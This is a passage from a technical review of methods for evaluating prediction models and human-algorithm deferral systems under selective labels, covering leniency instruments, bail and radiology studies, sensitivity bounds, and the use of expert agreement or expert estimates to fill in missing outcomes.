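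In Group B, the original officer approved 50% of applicants, of whom 10% defaulted. The lenient colleague approved 95%, of whom 32.9% defaulted. A straight line through these two points gives a default rate of 35.4% at full approval, close to the true 35%.

The colleague's approval rate was already near 100%, so the line extended only 5 points beyond the data. Now suppose the most lenient officer available had approved 280 of the 400, with 44 defaults. The line would pass through a default rate of 10% at 50% approval and 15.7% at 70%, and would reach 24.3% at full approval. That estimate would be too low because officers tend to approve the riskiest applicants last, so the true curve gets steeper above 70%, where there is no data. An evaluator should therefore report the most lenient decision-maker's approval rate and try fitting curves as well as straight lines.

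Arnold and others developed the method to measure racial discrimination in New York bail decisions. They tested whether judges released Black and white defendants at different rates when the defendants had the same potential for misconduct. This test required the average risk of misconduct in each group, including detained defendants. They attributed about two thirds of the gap in release rates to discrimination.

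### Judges who override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, use extrapolation to study something close to a deferral system. In a large mid-Atlantic city, an algorithm gives each defendant a risk score and recommends release or detention, and a judge makes the final decision. Judges often overrule the recommendation, for defendants the algorithm rates low-risk and high-risk alike. Angelova and colleagues examine whether these overrides reduce pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

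One approach compares each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants. If a judge overrides the algorithm only because she prefers to release more people, the two will have the same misconduct rate. If her rate is lower, she is better than the algorithm at predicting who will offend or fail to appear.

To match a judge who releases 70% of defendants, the algorithm would release the 70% with the lowest scores. Judges detained some of these people, so the outcomes of those defendants are missing. The researchers therefore compare judges' release and misconduct rates among defendants with scores below the cutoff, and extrapolate to a judge who would release all of them. They repeat this for cutoffs that cover the full range of judges' release rates, then estimate the share of judges who do better or worse than the algorithm, allowing for sampling error in each judge's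 figures.

On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than they would have by overriding at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same pattern, including the 90% figure, in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

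The finding about the 10% matters for designing deferral systems because a comparison across judges can show that experts know something a model couldn't learn. An evaluation that assumes ignorability can never show this. Angelova and colleagues tested the finding further by training a new algorithm to predict the judges' release decisions from the recorded information. The more skilled judges did better than the algorithm's imitation of them, which suggests that they made good use of facts missing from the records. The less skilled judges did worse than their imitation, so whatever they added to the recorded information was mostly noise.

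The skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so a court couldn't have told them apart by counting overrides. They also had similar demographics, politics and experience, except that the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey about setting money bail, the less skilled judges put more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the more skilled judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. After a defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable benefit.

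A court could respond by letting only some judges override the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight suits every decision-maker. A deferral rule needs to depend on which expert is available, because a rule based on the average expert's accuracy would send no cases to the 10% who could improve on the model.

The results held up when the researchers used straight-line or more flexible extrapolations, and when they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and computed limits for the remaining defendants. Results were also similar for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes taken separately.

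The exclusion condition is more of a worry. The skilled judges were much more likely to set conditions meant to address the defendant's underlying problems, such as counselling or treatment for substance abuse. If those conditions prevent some misconduct, part of the judges' apparent skill at prediction comes from the conditions they set. The court would still benefit from these judges, but sending them more release decisions wouldn't help if someone else set the conditions.

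### When decision-makers differ in skill

The main objection to using decision-makers as an instrument concerns monotonicity, the assumption that a lenient officer approves everyone a strict officer would approve. Many studies that use judges this way rely on it. Angelova and colleagues point out that in their setting it effectively requires all judges to be equally skilled at predicting misconduct. If two judges assess defendants differently, the stricter one will sometimes release someone the more lenient one would detain.

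Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) made this objection with evidence from radiologists who read chest X-rays for pneumonia. The missing outcomes are the reverse of those in lending. If a radiologist clears a patient who has pneumonia, the patient often comes back sicker and the hospital learns of the mistake. But patients diagnosed with pneumonia get treatment, and the hospital has no reliable way to find out whether the diagnosis was right.

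If radiologists differed only in how readily they diagnose, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. Chan and others found that they missed more. A small example shows what this does to the instrument. Each of two radiologists reads 100 X-rays from the same pool:

| | Diagnosed | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 − T |
| Radiologist 2 | 16 | 3 | 19 − T |

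Here T is the number of patients per 100 who have pneumonia. Radiologist 2 diagnoses 6 more patients but finds 2 fewer of those who have pneumonia. Dividing the second difference by the first gives a pneumonia rate of −2/6, or −33%, among the extra patients, which is impossible. In less extreme cases the result would be wrong but plausible, so the error could go unnoticed.

Chan and others respond with a model in which radiologists can differ in skill and in their threshold for diagnosis. Each radiologist sees a noisy signal of how likely the patient is to have pneumonia, and diagnoses pneumonia if the signal passes the threshold. Skill is how closely the signal follows the patient's true condition. The threshold reflects how the radiologist weighs a missed case against a false alarm. Lowering the threshold produces more diagnoses, fewer misses and more false alarms, while greater skill can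 reduce both kinds of error.

The hospital's records give each radiologist's diagnosis rate and miss rate. Random assignment makes T the same for every radiologist, so once the researchers have estimated T, these two rates determine each radiologist's skill and threshold. In the example, Radiologist 2 must be less skilled even if T is unknown, because Radiologist 2 has 2 more misses and 8 more false alarms whatever the value of T, and a difference in threshold could not cause both.

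Chan and others estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions. In their model, skill also helps explain why radiologists who diagnose pneumonia more often tend to miss more cases of it. A missed pneumonia is worse than an unnecessary treatment, so a radiologist who can't read the images well is right to diagnose more often. Telling all radiologists to diagnose at the same rate would therefore make the less skilled ones miss more cases. They find that improving skill does more good than a uniform guideline.

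The model assumes that the noise in the radiologist's signal has a particular statistical form and that a single number can describe skill. It therefore can't represent a radiologist who is excellent with young patients and poor with old ones, even though deferral rules try to exploit that kind of variation. An evaluator could estimate the model separately for each group of patients, but would need many more X-rays per radiologist.

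Contraction doesn't need monotonicity, because it compares two totals from similar caseloads, though a skilled lenient officer will make the model look better than it is. The ranges don't need monotonicity either, and differences in skill can even narrow them. If a third officer approved 60 of 100 applicants and 12 defaulted, the range for the default rate would shrink from 9–19% to 12–19%. The same figures would prove that monotonicity fails, since under monotonicity the lenient officer would have approved the equivalent of all 60 people and seen at least 12 defaults, not 9.

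Extrapolation doesn't require equal skill, but it can go wrong if skill and leniency are related. Suppose the most lenient officers are also the worst at spotting defaulters. The default rate among approved applicants then rises faster with leniency than it would for any one officer, so the extrapolated rate is too high. Angelova and colleagues found skilled judges spread evenly across the range of release rates, which is reassuring for their setting, although they used the extrapolations to identify those judges. The evidence on radiologists shows that evaluators can't assume the same pattern elsewhere.

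## Bounding accuracy when experts used unrecorded information

If a bank has only one loan officer, an evaluator can't use a more lenient officer's approvals to fill in the missing outcomes for refused applicants. The evaluator can still calculate the best and worst accuracy consistent with the records, then narrow that range with assumptions about those applicants.

### Ranges that assume nothing

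If all 260 refused applicants in the loan example would have defaulted, the officer's accuracy is 92.6% and the accuracy of the model that approves everyone is 66.6%. If all 260 would have repaid, the two figures are reversed, so both systems have the same possible range, from 66.6% to 92.6%.

| | Lowest possible | Highest possible | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's accuracy | 66.6% | 92.6% | 79.2% |
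| Model's accuracy | 66.6% | 92.6% | 80.0% |
| Team's gain over the officer | −6 points | +6 points | +4.8 points |
| Team's gain over the model | −20 points | +20 points | +4.0 points |

These limits are called worst-case bounds. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) cites the economist Charles Manski's work from 1989 and 1994 for them. A worst-case range for accuracy is exactly as wide as the share of cases without an outcome, which is 26 percentage points here. More applications of the same kind wouldn't narrow it.

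The team's accuracy also lies between 66.6% and 92.6%, so the three ranges don't show which system is best. Subtracting one range from another gives a difference of −26 to +26 points for every pair, which is far too wide for the team and the officer. A difference of −26 would require the 200 refused applicants in Group B to repay when the evaluator scores the team and default when the evaluator scores the officer. But the team leaves Group B to the officer, so those applicants affect both scores equally. Only the 60 refused applicants in Group A can make the scores differ, by at most 6 points either way. In general, if two systems disagree on a share d of all cases and none of those cases has an observed outcome, the difference in accuracy lies between −d and +d.

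### Sensitivity analysis and breakdown values

Both ranges for the team's gain include zero, but their extremes are implausible. If all 200 people refused in Group B would have repaid, the officer would have done far worse than chance. Sensitivity analysis uses a milder assumption and shows how the answer changes as the evaluator relaxes it. One version assumes that refused applicants would default between 1 and Γ times as often as approved applicants with the same records. Setting Γ to 1 gives ignorability.

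| Γ | Team's accuracy minus officer's (points) | Team's accuracy minus model's (points) | Team's earnings minus model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.8 | −16 | −$8,000 |
| 2 | +3.6 to +4.8 | −16 to −12 | −$8,000 to +$4,000 |
| 5 | 0 to +4.8 | −16 to 0 | −$8,000 to +$40,000 |
| 6 | −1.2 to +4.8 | −16 to +4 | −$8,000 to +$52,000 |
| 10 | −6 to +4.8 | −16 to +20 | −$8,000 to +$100,000 |

In Group B, 10% of approved applicants defaulted. The officer's refusals there are right more often than wrong if more than half of the refused applicants would have defaulted, which is more than 5 times the rate among approved applicants. The officer is therefore more accurate than the model if the multiple exceeds 5, and the true multiple is 6.

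The breakdown value of a conclusion is the smallest Γ at which the conclusion might no longer hold. Under ignorability, the evaluator concluded that approving everyone is more accurate than using the team and also earns more. The breakdown value is 5 for the conclusion about accuracy but only 1.67 for the one about earnings. A default costs five times what a repaid loan earns, so lending to the refused applicants loses money once more than one in six would default. An evaluator should therefore compute the breakdown value for the measure the bank cares about.

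The conclusion that the team is more accurate than the officer also has a breakdown value of 5, but it is much safer because it depends only on Group A, where the officer refused people at random and the true multiple is 1. An evaluator who knows something about how the officer worked can set a different Γ for each group.

A report should state the breakdown value in terms a loan manager could dispute, such as "Approving everyone is more accurate than the team unless refused applicants in Group B would default more than five times as often as approved applicants with the same records." The report should also allow for sampling error. With 20 defaults among 200 approved applicants, the 95% interval for the default rate runs from about 6% to 14%, so the breakdown value could be anywhere from 3.5 to 8.6, and a cautious evaluator would report 3.5.

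A high breakdown value isn't proof. Five times the default rate sounds like a lot, yet the conclusion in that sentence is false.

### The marginal sensitivity model

Instead of limiting how much the outcomes differ, an evaluator can limit how far unrecorded information shifted the decisions. The usual way is the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. As Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, define it, e(x) is the propensity given the recorded features x, and e(x, u) is the propensity given those features and the unrecorded information u. The model assumes that

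1/Λ ≤ [ e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u)) ] ÷ [ e(x) / (1 − e(x)) ] ≤ Λ

Each bracketed term is the odds of approval. The officer approves half of Group B, so the odds are 1 to 1. If Λ is 3, the unrecorded information can change an applicant's odds only within the range from 1 to 3 up to 3 to 1, so each applicant's chance of approval is between 25% and 75%.

The two kinds of limit are closely related. By Bayes' theorem, among applicants with the same records,

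(default rate of the refused) / (default rate of the approved) = (odds of approval for everyone) / (odds of approval for those who would default)

The officer approved 20 of the 140 people in Group B who would default, so their odds of approval are 1 to 6. Dividing 1 by 1/6 gives the multiple of 6. A limit of Λ on the shift in odds therefore limits the multiple to Λ, but it allows refused applicants to be either safer or riskier than approved ones.

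Rambachan and colleagues prefer to set the limit on outcomes, because it is hard to say how an unrecorded fact influenced a person's past decisions. If the officer refuses everyone who shows the cue, for instance, their odds of approval are zero and no finite Λ describes the cue's effect. It still makes sense to say that refused applicants default six times as often, and a credit manager may have a view on whether that is plausible. In consumer lending, a loan also goes ahead only if the bank offers it and the applicant accepts, so a limit on the odds would have to cover both decisions.

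Evaluators should check which scale a paper uses, because some papers limit the odds of the outcome rather than its rate. In Group B, the odds of default are 1 to 9 among approved applicants and 3 to 2 among refused ones, so confounding that is 6 on the rate scale is 13.5 on the odds scale. The breakdown value likewise rises from 5 to 9. The two scales nearly agree when the outcome is rare among both refused and approved applicants.

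### Bounds on a model's performance

Rambachan and colleagues built a general method that turns any limit of this kind into a range for a model's performance. Let δ(x) be the default rate of refused applicants with features x minus that of approved applicants with the same features. The overall default rate for those features is then

m(x) + (1 − e(x)) · δ(x)

where m(x) is the default rate among the approved. The evaluator chooses a lower and an upper limit for δ(x). Setting both to zero gives ignorability, and setting them as far apart as possible gives the worst-case bounds. The method also requires overlap.

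The limits can come from a multiple Γ, from differences between randomly assigned officers, or from a proxy outcome that the bank sees for everyone, such as default on another lender's credit card. Suppose half of the refused applicants in Group B later default on a card. Among approved applicants, the card and the loan turn out differently in 15% of cases, and the bank assumes the same rate for refused applicants. Between 35% and 65% of the refused applicants would then have defaulted on the loan. Anywhere in this range, the team earns at least $22,000 more than the model, but either could be more accurate because the range includes 50%.

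With a multiple Γ, the highest possible default rate is the average over all applicants of

m(X) + (Γ − 1) · (1 − e(X)) · m(X)

For Group B with Γ = 6, this is 10% + 5 × 0.5 × 10%, or 35%, which is the true rate. Rambachan and colleagues estimate each part with a doubly robust correction and cross-fitting. Measures such as sensitivity need another step because their denominator includes the number of people who would default, which is also uncertain. The method therefore searches for the permitted missing outcomes that make the whole ratio as large or as small as possible.

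In a simulation with 5,000 cases and 500 recorded features, the researchers estimated the upper limit on each case's risk. Their error was 1.9% larger than if they had known m and e exactly. Plugging fitted models directly into the formula made the error 18.4% larger.

They then applied the method to 372,346 personal-loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third became loans, and 2.0% of those defaulted within five months. They trained a credit score on the funded loans and measured its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Under ignorability, the error was 0.143. If unfunded applicants could default up to twice as often as funded ones with the same records, the error could be anywhere from 0.138 to 0.182.

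The score was also less accurate for applicants with below-median incomes, with an error of 0.169 compared with 0.136 for the others. The breakdown value for this difference was 1.69, meaning that the score could be equally accurate for both groups only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same records. The finding depends on the measure, since the two groups' AUROCs were nearly equal even under ignorability (0.616 and 0.603).

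These errors are surprisingly large. At a default rate of 2%, predicting 2% for every funded applicant would give a mean squared error of about 0.02. The results are therefore more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to how well a bank's working credit score performs.

### Comparing a model with current decisions

*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea that shared uncertainty cancels to a comparison between a proposed model and the people it might replace. Outcomes are known for the cases the humans approved, and the unknown outcomes of cases both would refuse cancel out. The remaining uncertainty comes from the cases the humans refused and the model would approve.

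They prove that removing the shared part narrows the range for accuracy by at least twice the uncertainty about the cases that both refuse. In the loan example, the team and the officer both refuse 200 of the 1,000 applicants, or 20%, and the range shrinks by 40 points, from 52 to 12. The range for precision doesn't narrow, because precision concerns only approved cases, and the ones that both approve already have outcomes.

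The method assumes that each kind of case had some chance of either decision, even given the unrecorded information, and that the new policy uses only recorded features. The second condition holds when comparing a deferral team with the expert alone, even though the team's expert sees more than the records show. The team and the expert make the same decision on deferred cases, so the comparison involves only the cases that the model keeps, and the model uses only recorded features.

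For each case, the evaluator multiplies the probability that the humans refused it by the probability that the model would approve it and by the highest or lowest outcome rate that the chosen assumption allows. Averaging these products gives the upper or lower bound on the uncertain part. The assumption can be the marginal sensitivity model, an instrumental variable or a similar restriction. Guerdan and colleagues provide a simple estimator with cross-fitting and, for the marginal sensitivity model, a doubly robust estimator that converges faster.

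Their application uses about 48,000 records of patients whom a health-care provider considered for a programme for high-risk patients. Physicians used an algorithm's score to help decide whom to enrol, and the alternative was to let the algorithm decide alone. The records had no physician identifiers that could have served as an instrument, so the researchers used the marginal sensitivity model. They examined negative predictive value, the share of unenrolled patients who did not need the programme.

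The algorithm alone did worse than physicians with the algorithm. The range for the difference excluded zero in every patient group examined except White patients under 65. Subtracting separate ranges for the two policies would have supported that conclusion only for patients aged 65 and over. The algorithm alone also had a higher expected loss if turning away a sick patient was ten times as bad as enrolling a healthy one. The data were a synthetic copy that kept only the means and covariances of the real records, and the researchers say the findings aren't a conclusive assessment of either policy. In small simulated samples, however, the wider range obtained by subtraction contained the true difference more often, because it left more room for estimation error.

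### Fairness frontiers and tail risks

Regulators may ask whether any other algorithm would treat two groups more fairly without losing accuracy. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* studies the frontier of algorithms for which no alternative improves fairness or either group's accuracy without worsening another of these. The paper gives a test of whether an existing yes-or-no algorithm could be on this frontier, with no assumption about why outcomes are missing. The test measures accuracy by classification error and fairness by the gap between the groups' approval rates. That gap is known exactly even when outcomes are missing, because approval rates depend only on decisions.

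If the existing algorithm can't be on the frontier, the paper constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. For example, suppose a lender approved 95% of a certain kind of applicant and 2% of those approved defaulted. Even if the other 5% would all have defaulted, the overall default rate would be under 7%, so an algorithm that refuses most of these applicants is making mistakes. If both groups include such applicants, approving the same share of each group fixes some of the mistakes without widening the gap.

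The paper's confidence sets and its tests for a less discriminatory alternative still require ignorability. Its software and empirical applications are in development, so there is no evidence yet of how often real algorithms fail the assumption-free test.

Average accuracy can also hide a small number of very large errors. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) derives ranges for conditional value-at-risk, here a model's average loss on the worst 5% or 10% of cases. In this paper, the limit Γ applies to the odds of the outcome. If the upper end of the range is below the acceptable loss even after it is widened for sampling error, the model meets the requirement for every set of missing outcomes that Γ allows.

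In one of Mansouri's simulations, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases reduced the average width of the reported range from 0.614 to 0.147. The part of that width caused by missing outcomes stayed at 0.095, and more data of the same kind would not have removed it.

Mansouri also compared three models on 390,644 LendingClub loan applications from 2012. The model with the lowest tail loss among issued loans had the highest estimated tail loss among all applicants, even assuming ignorability. This estimate is fragile because LendingClub issued no loans to the 180,903 applicants with recorded credit scores below 660. Overlap therefore fails for nearly half the data, and the results for that group depend on extrapolation.

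A low certified tail loss doesn't make a model useful either. A forecast that gives everyone a 50% chance of default always has a squared error of 0.25, so its tail loss is exactly 0.25. The trained models in Mansouri's audit experiment had higher tail losses, around 0.86, but their mean error was lower, at about 0.135, and unlike the constant forecast they could distinguish between applicants.

### Justifying a value of Γ

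An evaluator can't determine Γ from the records, for the same reason that the records can't be used to test ignorability. One of the two ways Jin and colleagues describe to choose Λ is to assume that the unrecorded information affects the decision about as much as a recorded feature does. The evaluator leaves out each recorded feature in turn and measures how much the estimated odds of the decision change.

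This can go wrong in the loan example, where the only recorded feature is the group. The odds of approval are 9 to 1 in Group A, 1 to 1 in Group B and about 2.8 to 1 overall, so leaving out the group changes the odds by a factor of at most 3.2. Setting Λ to 3.2 would limit the default rate among refused applicants in Group B to at most 32%, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model is more accurate than the team. The error arises because the unrecorded cue has a stronger effect than anything in the records, which is likely when an organisation keeps an expert to use information the model lacks.

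The second way uses a natural or deliberate experiment as a benchmark. In a study of a job-training programme that had assigned eligibility at random, Jin and colleagues chose the smallest Λ at which the model's lower limit no longer exceeded the lower limit from the randomisation. A bank could do something similar with two officers. The lenient colleague's records in Group B showed that between 105 and 125 of the original officer's 200 refused applicants would have defaulted, so the multiple is between 5.25 and 6.25. The bank can use this range directly in that branch, without a sensitivity analysis, but the multiple is a reasonable starting point for a similar branch with only one officer.

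Published data can give a rough idea of how much riskier refused applicants are than accepted applicants with the same records. At the Spanish lender Monedo, loans to randomly approved applicants went bad 1.7 times as often as loans approved in the usual way. The ratio for refused applicants alone would be higher, since the random group includes people the lender would have accepted anyway. Comparing applicants with the same records would probably lower the ratio, because the records explain part of the difference.

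Evaluators can also ask experts what unrecorded information they used, though most people find it hard to list everything that influenced them. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) suggest showing a decision-maker two cases with the same recorded features, only one of which received treatment, and asking why. The recorded features can't explain the difference, so the answer should identify something unrecorded. If exact matches are rare, the evaluator can pair cases with the same propensity for treatment, or choose pairs in which the treated patient looks less ill on every recorded measure. A loan officer shown a matched pair of applicants from Group B, one approved and one refused, might name the cue, which the bank could then start recording.

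For example, adjusting for recorded features in three databases suggested that mechanical ventilation in intensive care increased deaths among the patients who received it. Experts would reject that conclusion, so the researchers treat it as a near-certain sign of unobserved confounding.

The researchers used clinical notes as a proxy for the physicians' knowledge rather than questioning any physicians. They used a language model to predict ventilation from the notes and the recorded features. For each of 2,000 pairs, they deleted one medical concept at a time from the treated patient's notes and recorded the concepts whose removal lowered the predicted chance of ventilation by more than 1%. They judged 17 of the 20 most frequent concepts, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, to be clinically plausible reasons for ventilation. But adjusting for the plausible concepts didn't significantly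 change the estimated effect, which still suggested harm.

Plečko and colleagues suspect the notes mention these conditions for too few of the patients who had them. It is unknown whether real physicians would do better, and the method would miss cues they use unconsciously. For now, the interviews are more useful for deciding what to record next than for setting Γ.

### Whether wide ranges are useful

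Γ replaces ignorability with another untestable assumption, but this one is a number that people who know the business can argue about. A manager might object that a range from −16 to +4 points doesn't help anyone choose a system, though reporting it shows how much depends on the assumption.

Mansouri offers some evidence on the first point from an experiment on issued loans with known repayment. The experiment hid about 55% of the outcomes, with the odds of being hidden differing by a factor of 3 depending on the outcome, and repeated this 20 times. With the correct Γ, the method ranked 37 of 60 pairs of models by their loss on the worst 5% of cases, all correctly, and left 23 undecided. An analysis that assumed ignorability ranked all 120 pairs across two definitions of the tail and got 16 wrong. Which approach is better depends on how harmful it would be to choose the wrong model. A real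 evaluator also wouldn't know the correct Γ. When the assumed value was below 2, the ranges before any allowance for sampling error never contained the true tail loss.

When the comparison is undecided, a bank can keep its current system until a new one is better for every plausible Γ. It can also train a deferral rule to do as well as possible in the worst case the range allows. Or it can collect more outcomes, perhaps through a randomised trial, which produces ranges of its own. The sensitivity analysis helps the bank choose which outcomes to collect. Mansouri prioritises cases whose hidden outcomes are very uncertain and would greatly affect the model's loss. In the loan experiment, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about loss above a fixed threshold, compared with 16% when Mansouri picked the cases at random.

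## Filling missing outcomes with expert agreement or expert estimates

Experts' beliefs are another source of information about refused cases. If every loan officer at a bank refuses a certain kind of applicant, their agreement may be a sign that such applicants rarely repay. A bank can also ask a panel to estimate how likely each refused applicant was to default. Researchers have tried using expert agreement for calls to the Allegheny County hotline and panel estimates for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest.

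### Agreement as a substitute for an outcome

De-Arteaga and colleagues start with the cases that reweighting can't handle. If experts refuse every case of a certain kind, overlap fails and there are no labelled cases of that kind to reweight. These outcomes are missing because the experts agreed. If they agreed because they knew what the outcome would be, their decision can stand in for it.

To apply this idea, an analyst trains a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are recorded for every case. The analyst then adds a case to the training data, with the experts' decision as its label, if the predicted chance of a decision that reveals the outcome is below a small threshold. De-Arteaga and colleagues set the threshold at 5%. Inverse propensity weighting can then correct for the remaining selection bias if ignorability holds.

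Adding labels this way changed almost nothing on the hotline data, because workers screened out few calls with near certainty. The researchers then altered the data so that workers confidently and correctly screened out many more calls. A model trained only on observed outcomes did poorly on the altered data, but the problem was visible only when the test set included the added labels. Because the researchers made the workers' confident decisions correct, the experiment shows what the method can do if expert agreement means correctness, but doesn't test whether it does.

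### How label amalgamation works

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* develops the idea into a fuller method. It has a second aim, which is to compensate for recorded outcomes that capture only part of what experts care about. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions, and check that its probabilities are accurate.
2. Keep the cases where the predicted chance of a decision is above 95% and the expert actually made that decision.
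3. Drop the cases where one expert, or very few, drive the prediction.
4. Label the remaining cases with the experts' decision, and use the observed outcome everywhere else.
5. Train a classifier on these combined labels, which the paper calls amalgamated labels.

Step 3 is needed because usually only one expert sees each case, and cases are not assigned to experts at random. If one night-shift worker takes most calls of a certain kind, the model may be confident only because that worker is consistent. For each expert, the method therefore calculates how much each prediction would change if training gave slightly more weight to that expert's cases. A case passes if no expert noticeably changes the prediction, or if the influence is spread over several experts who mostly push it in the same direction.

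Finding agreement this way doesn't require ignorability. If workers respond to fear in a caller's voice, they will treat calls with identical records differently, and the predicted chance won't be close to 0 or 1. The drawback is that the method adds no labels for those calls. It also adds none in the loan example, because the officer approves 90% of Group A and 50% of Group B, both below the 95% level, and with only one officer there is no agreement to measure.

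The paper proves that amalgamation leaves the labels at least as accurate on average if, among the selected cases, the experts' decisions match the true target at least as often as the recorded outcomes do. This is close to true by definition, so the method's success depends on whether experts are right where they agree, which can't be determined from the records.

### Simulations with accurate and biased experts

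The same paper tests the method on emergency-room records with 20 simulated triage experts. Patients were defined as needing priority if they would be hospitalised, were over 65 or were in severe pain, but the recorded outcome was hospitalisation alone. In the first scenario, the experts were very accurate except on younger, pain-free patients who would be hospitalised, for whom they guessed. The other scenarios add a bias against women.

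The table gives each model's AUROC for predicting true need. The first figure in each cell comes from training with outcomes for all patients, and the second from training with outcomes only for patients the experts prioritised.

| Simulated experts | Observed outcomes only | Madras and colleagues' deferral method | Amalgamated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess on the hard cases | 0.796 / 0.782 | 0.767 / 0.584 | 0.858 / 0.846 |
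| Half of them screen out all women | 0.795 / 0.776 | 0.774 / 0.643 | 0.816 / 0.801 |
| All screen out 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 / 0.779 | 0.776 / 0.559 | 0.807 / 0.796 |
| One expert sees 95% of women and screens them all out | 0.795 / 0.776 | 0.777 / 0.513 | 0.801 / 0.787 |
| All screen out all women | 0.795 / 0.695 | 0.774 / 0.699 | 0.602 / 0.594 |

Amalgamation did best in the first four rows, but its advantage over training on outcomes alone was nearly the same whether or not outcomes were missing (0.064 and 0.062 in the first row). Most of the gain therefore came from the experts' attention to age and pain, which the recorded outcome did not include. The simulations are good evidence that expert agreement can make up for an incomplete outcome measure, but weaker evidence that it can replace missing outcomes.

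In the last row, every expert has the same prejudice. Their decisions about women are perfectly consistent, so those cases pass every check, and the model learns that women never need priority. With selective labels, the model trained on outcomes alone also performed poorly because it had no outcomes for any woman. The method was meant to repair this failure of overlap, but adding the experts' decisions made performance worse.

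The check on individual influence protects against one person's prejudice. In the fourth scenario, AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.60 when the researchers loosened that check almost completely.

They also suggest comparing the rates at which the model selects women and men before and after amalgamation, as a diagnostic. In the failure case, the difference between those rates moved 59 points against women. It also moved 10 to 21 points in the other three biased scenarios, where the method still worked. A shift can be legitimate if the groups' needs differ, but a very large one is a reason to investigate.

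### The hotline study

The paper then applies the method to 46,544 hotline calls, the first about each child between 2010 and 2014. The researchers trained the models on one outcome, placement outside the home, and held back two others for testing: whether the social worker who visited found the allegations substantiated, and whether the agency offered the family services. For each model, they looked at the quarter of investigated calls with the highest scores.

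A model trained on hotline workers' decisions found many more substantiated cases and families offered services than a model trained on placement, but was much worse at predicting placement. The amalgamated model did better than the placement model on the two held-back outcomes, substantiation and services, and predicted placement about as well. Madras and colleagues' method matched the amalgamated model only on placement.

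These results show that hotline workers look for kinds of risk that placement doesn't capture, but the test used only investigated calls, so it can't show what would have happened after the calls that workers screened out. In the earlier analysis of this county's data, most near-certain decisions were to investigate, so most of the labels filled in from agreement were probably for calls that already had an outcome. Child-welfare staff also make the judgements about substantiation and services, and they may share the hotline workers' beliefs.

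The researchers also checked for racial effects. At least one Black child was involved in 40.5% of all calls, 48.8% of the top quarter selected by the placement model, and 50.0% of the top quarter selected by the amalgamated model. They take the similarity between the models as a preliminary sign that amalgamation neither worsens nor reduces racial disparities, although both models select calls involving Black children disproportionately often.

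### Asking experts what would have happened

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) collected the specialist estimates that Schoeffer and colleagues used in their cardiac-arrest models. The estimates cover 1,431 patients whose potential to recover was unknown. Most had died after treatment was withdrawn, and the rest had died of organ failure or another arrest.

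Groups of three or four specialists met in one-hour video calls. A presenter described each case, showed the original brain scans and recordings of brain activity, and answered questions from the medical record. Each specialist then independently estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued, on a seven-step scale from "no chance" to "more likely than not". The reviews took 1,032 hours of specialist time, or about 43 minutes per patient.

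All the specialists put the chance of recovery at 1% or more for 16% of the patients and below 1% for 36%, and they disagreed about the remaining 48%. The share of patients counted as having at least a 1% chance is therefore 64% if one specialist's estimate is enough, but 16% if all the specialists must agree.

The specialists knew that the patients had died, which may have lowered their estimates. Those who worked at the treating hospital also gave lower estimates than the others. They may have understood local care better or shared the beliefs that led to the withdrawals.

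### Separate tests for known and unknown outcomes

In their August 2026 study, Shen and colleagues used these estimates to change how researchers evaluate a prediction model. They divided nearly the same group of patients into 1,068 "certain" cases, where it was known whether the patient recovered, and 1,429 "uncertain" ones. For the certain cases, they reported AUROC and the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. For the uncertain cases, they reported the average absolute difference between the model's prediction and the mean expert estimate.

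Their neural network has a training loss with two parts:

loss = loss on certain cases + λ × (average squared gap from the expert estimates on uncertain cases)

A larger λ pulls predictions for uncertain patients towards the experts' estimates. A second setting gives extra weight to certain patients who didn't recover. The researchers compared the network with boosted trees, a standard method that combines many small decision trees. Lower values are better in the last two columns.

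| Model | AUROC, certain cases | Brier score, certain cases | Gap from experts, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Network, moderate pull towards experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Network, strong pull towards experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |
| Trees, known outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| Trees, known outcomes reweighted | 0.865 | 0.124 | 0.390 |
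| Trees, trained on expert averages too | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Trees, uncertain cases counted as no recovery | 0.873 | 0.193 | 0.140 |

The three networks look equally good by AUROC, but the first one's predictions for uncertain patients differ from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average, mostly because they are higher. Reweighting the trees by the chance that a patient's outcome was known barely reduced the gap. The models used nine facts from early in the hospital stay, while the experts saw the scans and could ask about anything in the record. So the uncertain patients may have been sicker than those nine facts suggest. The experts may also have been too pessimistic, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

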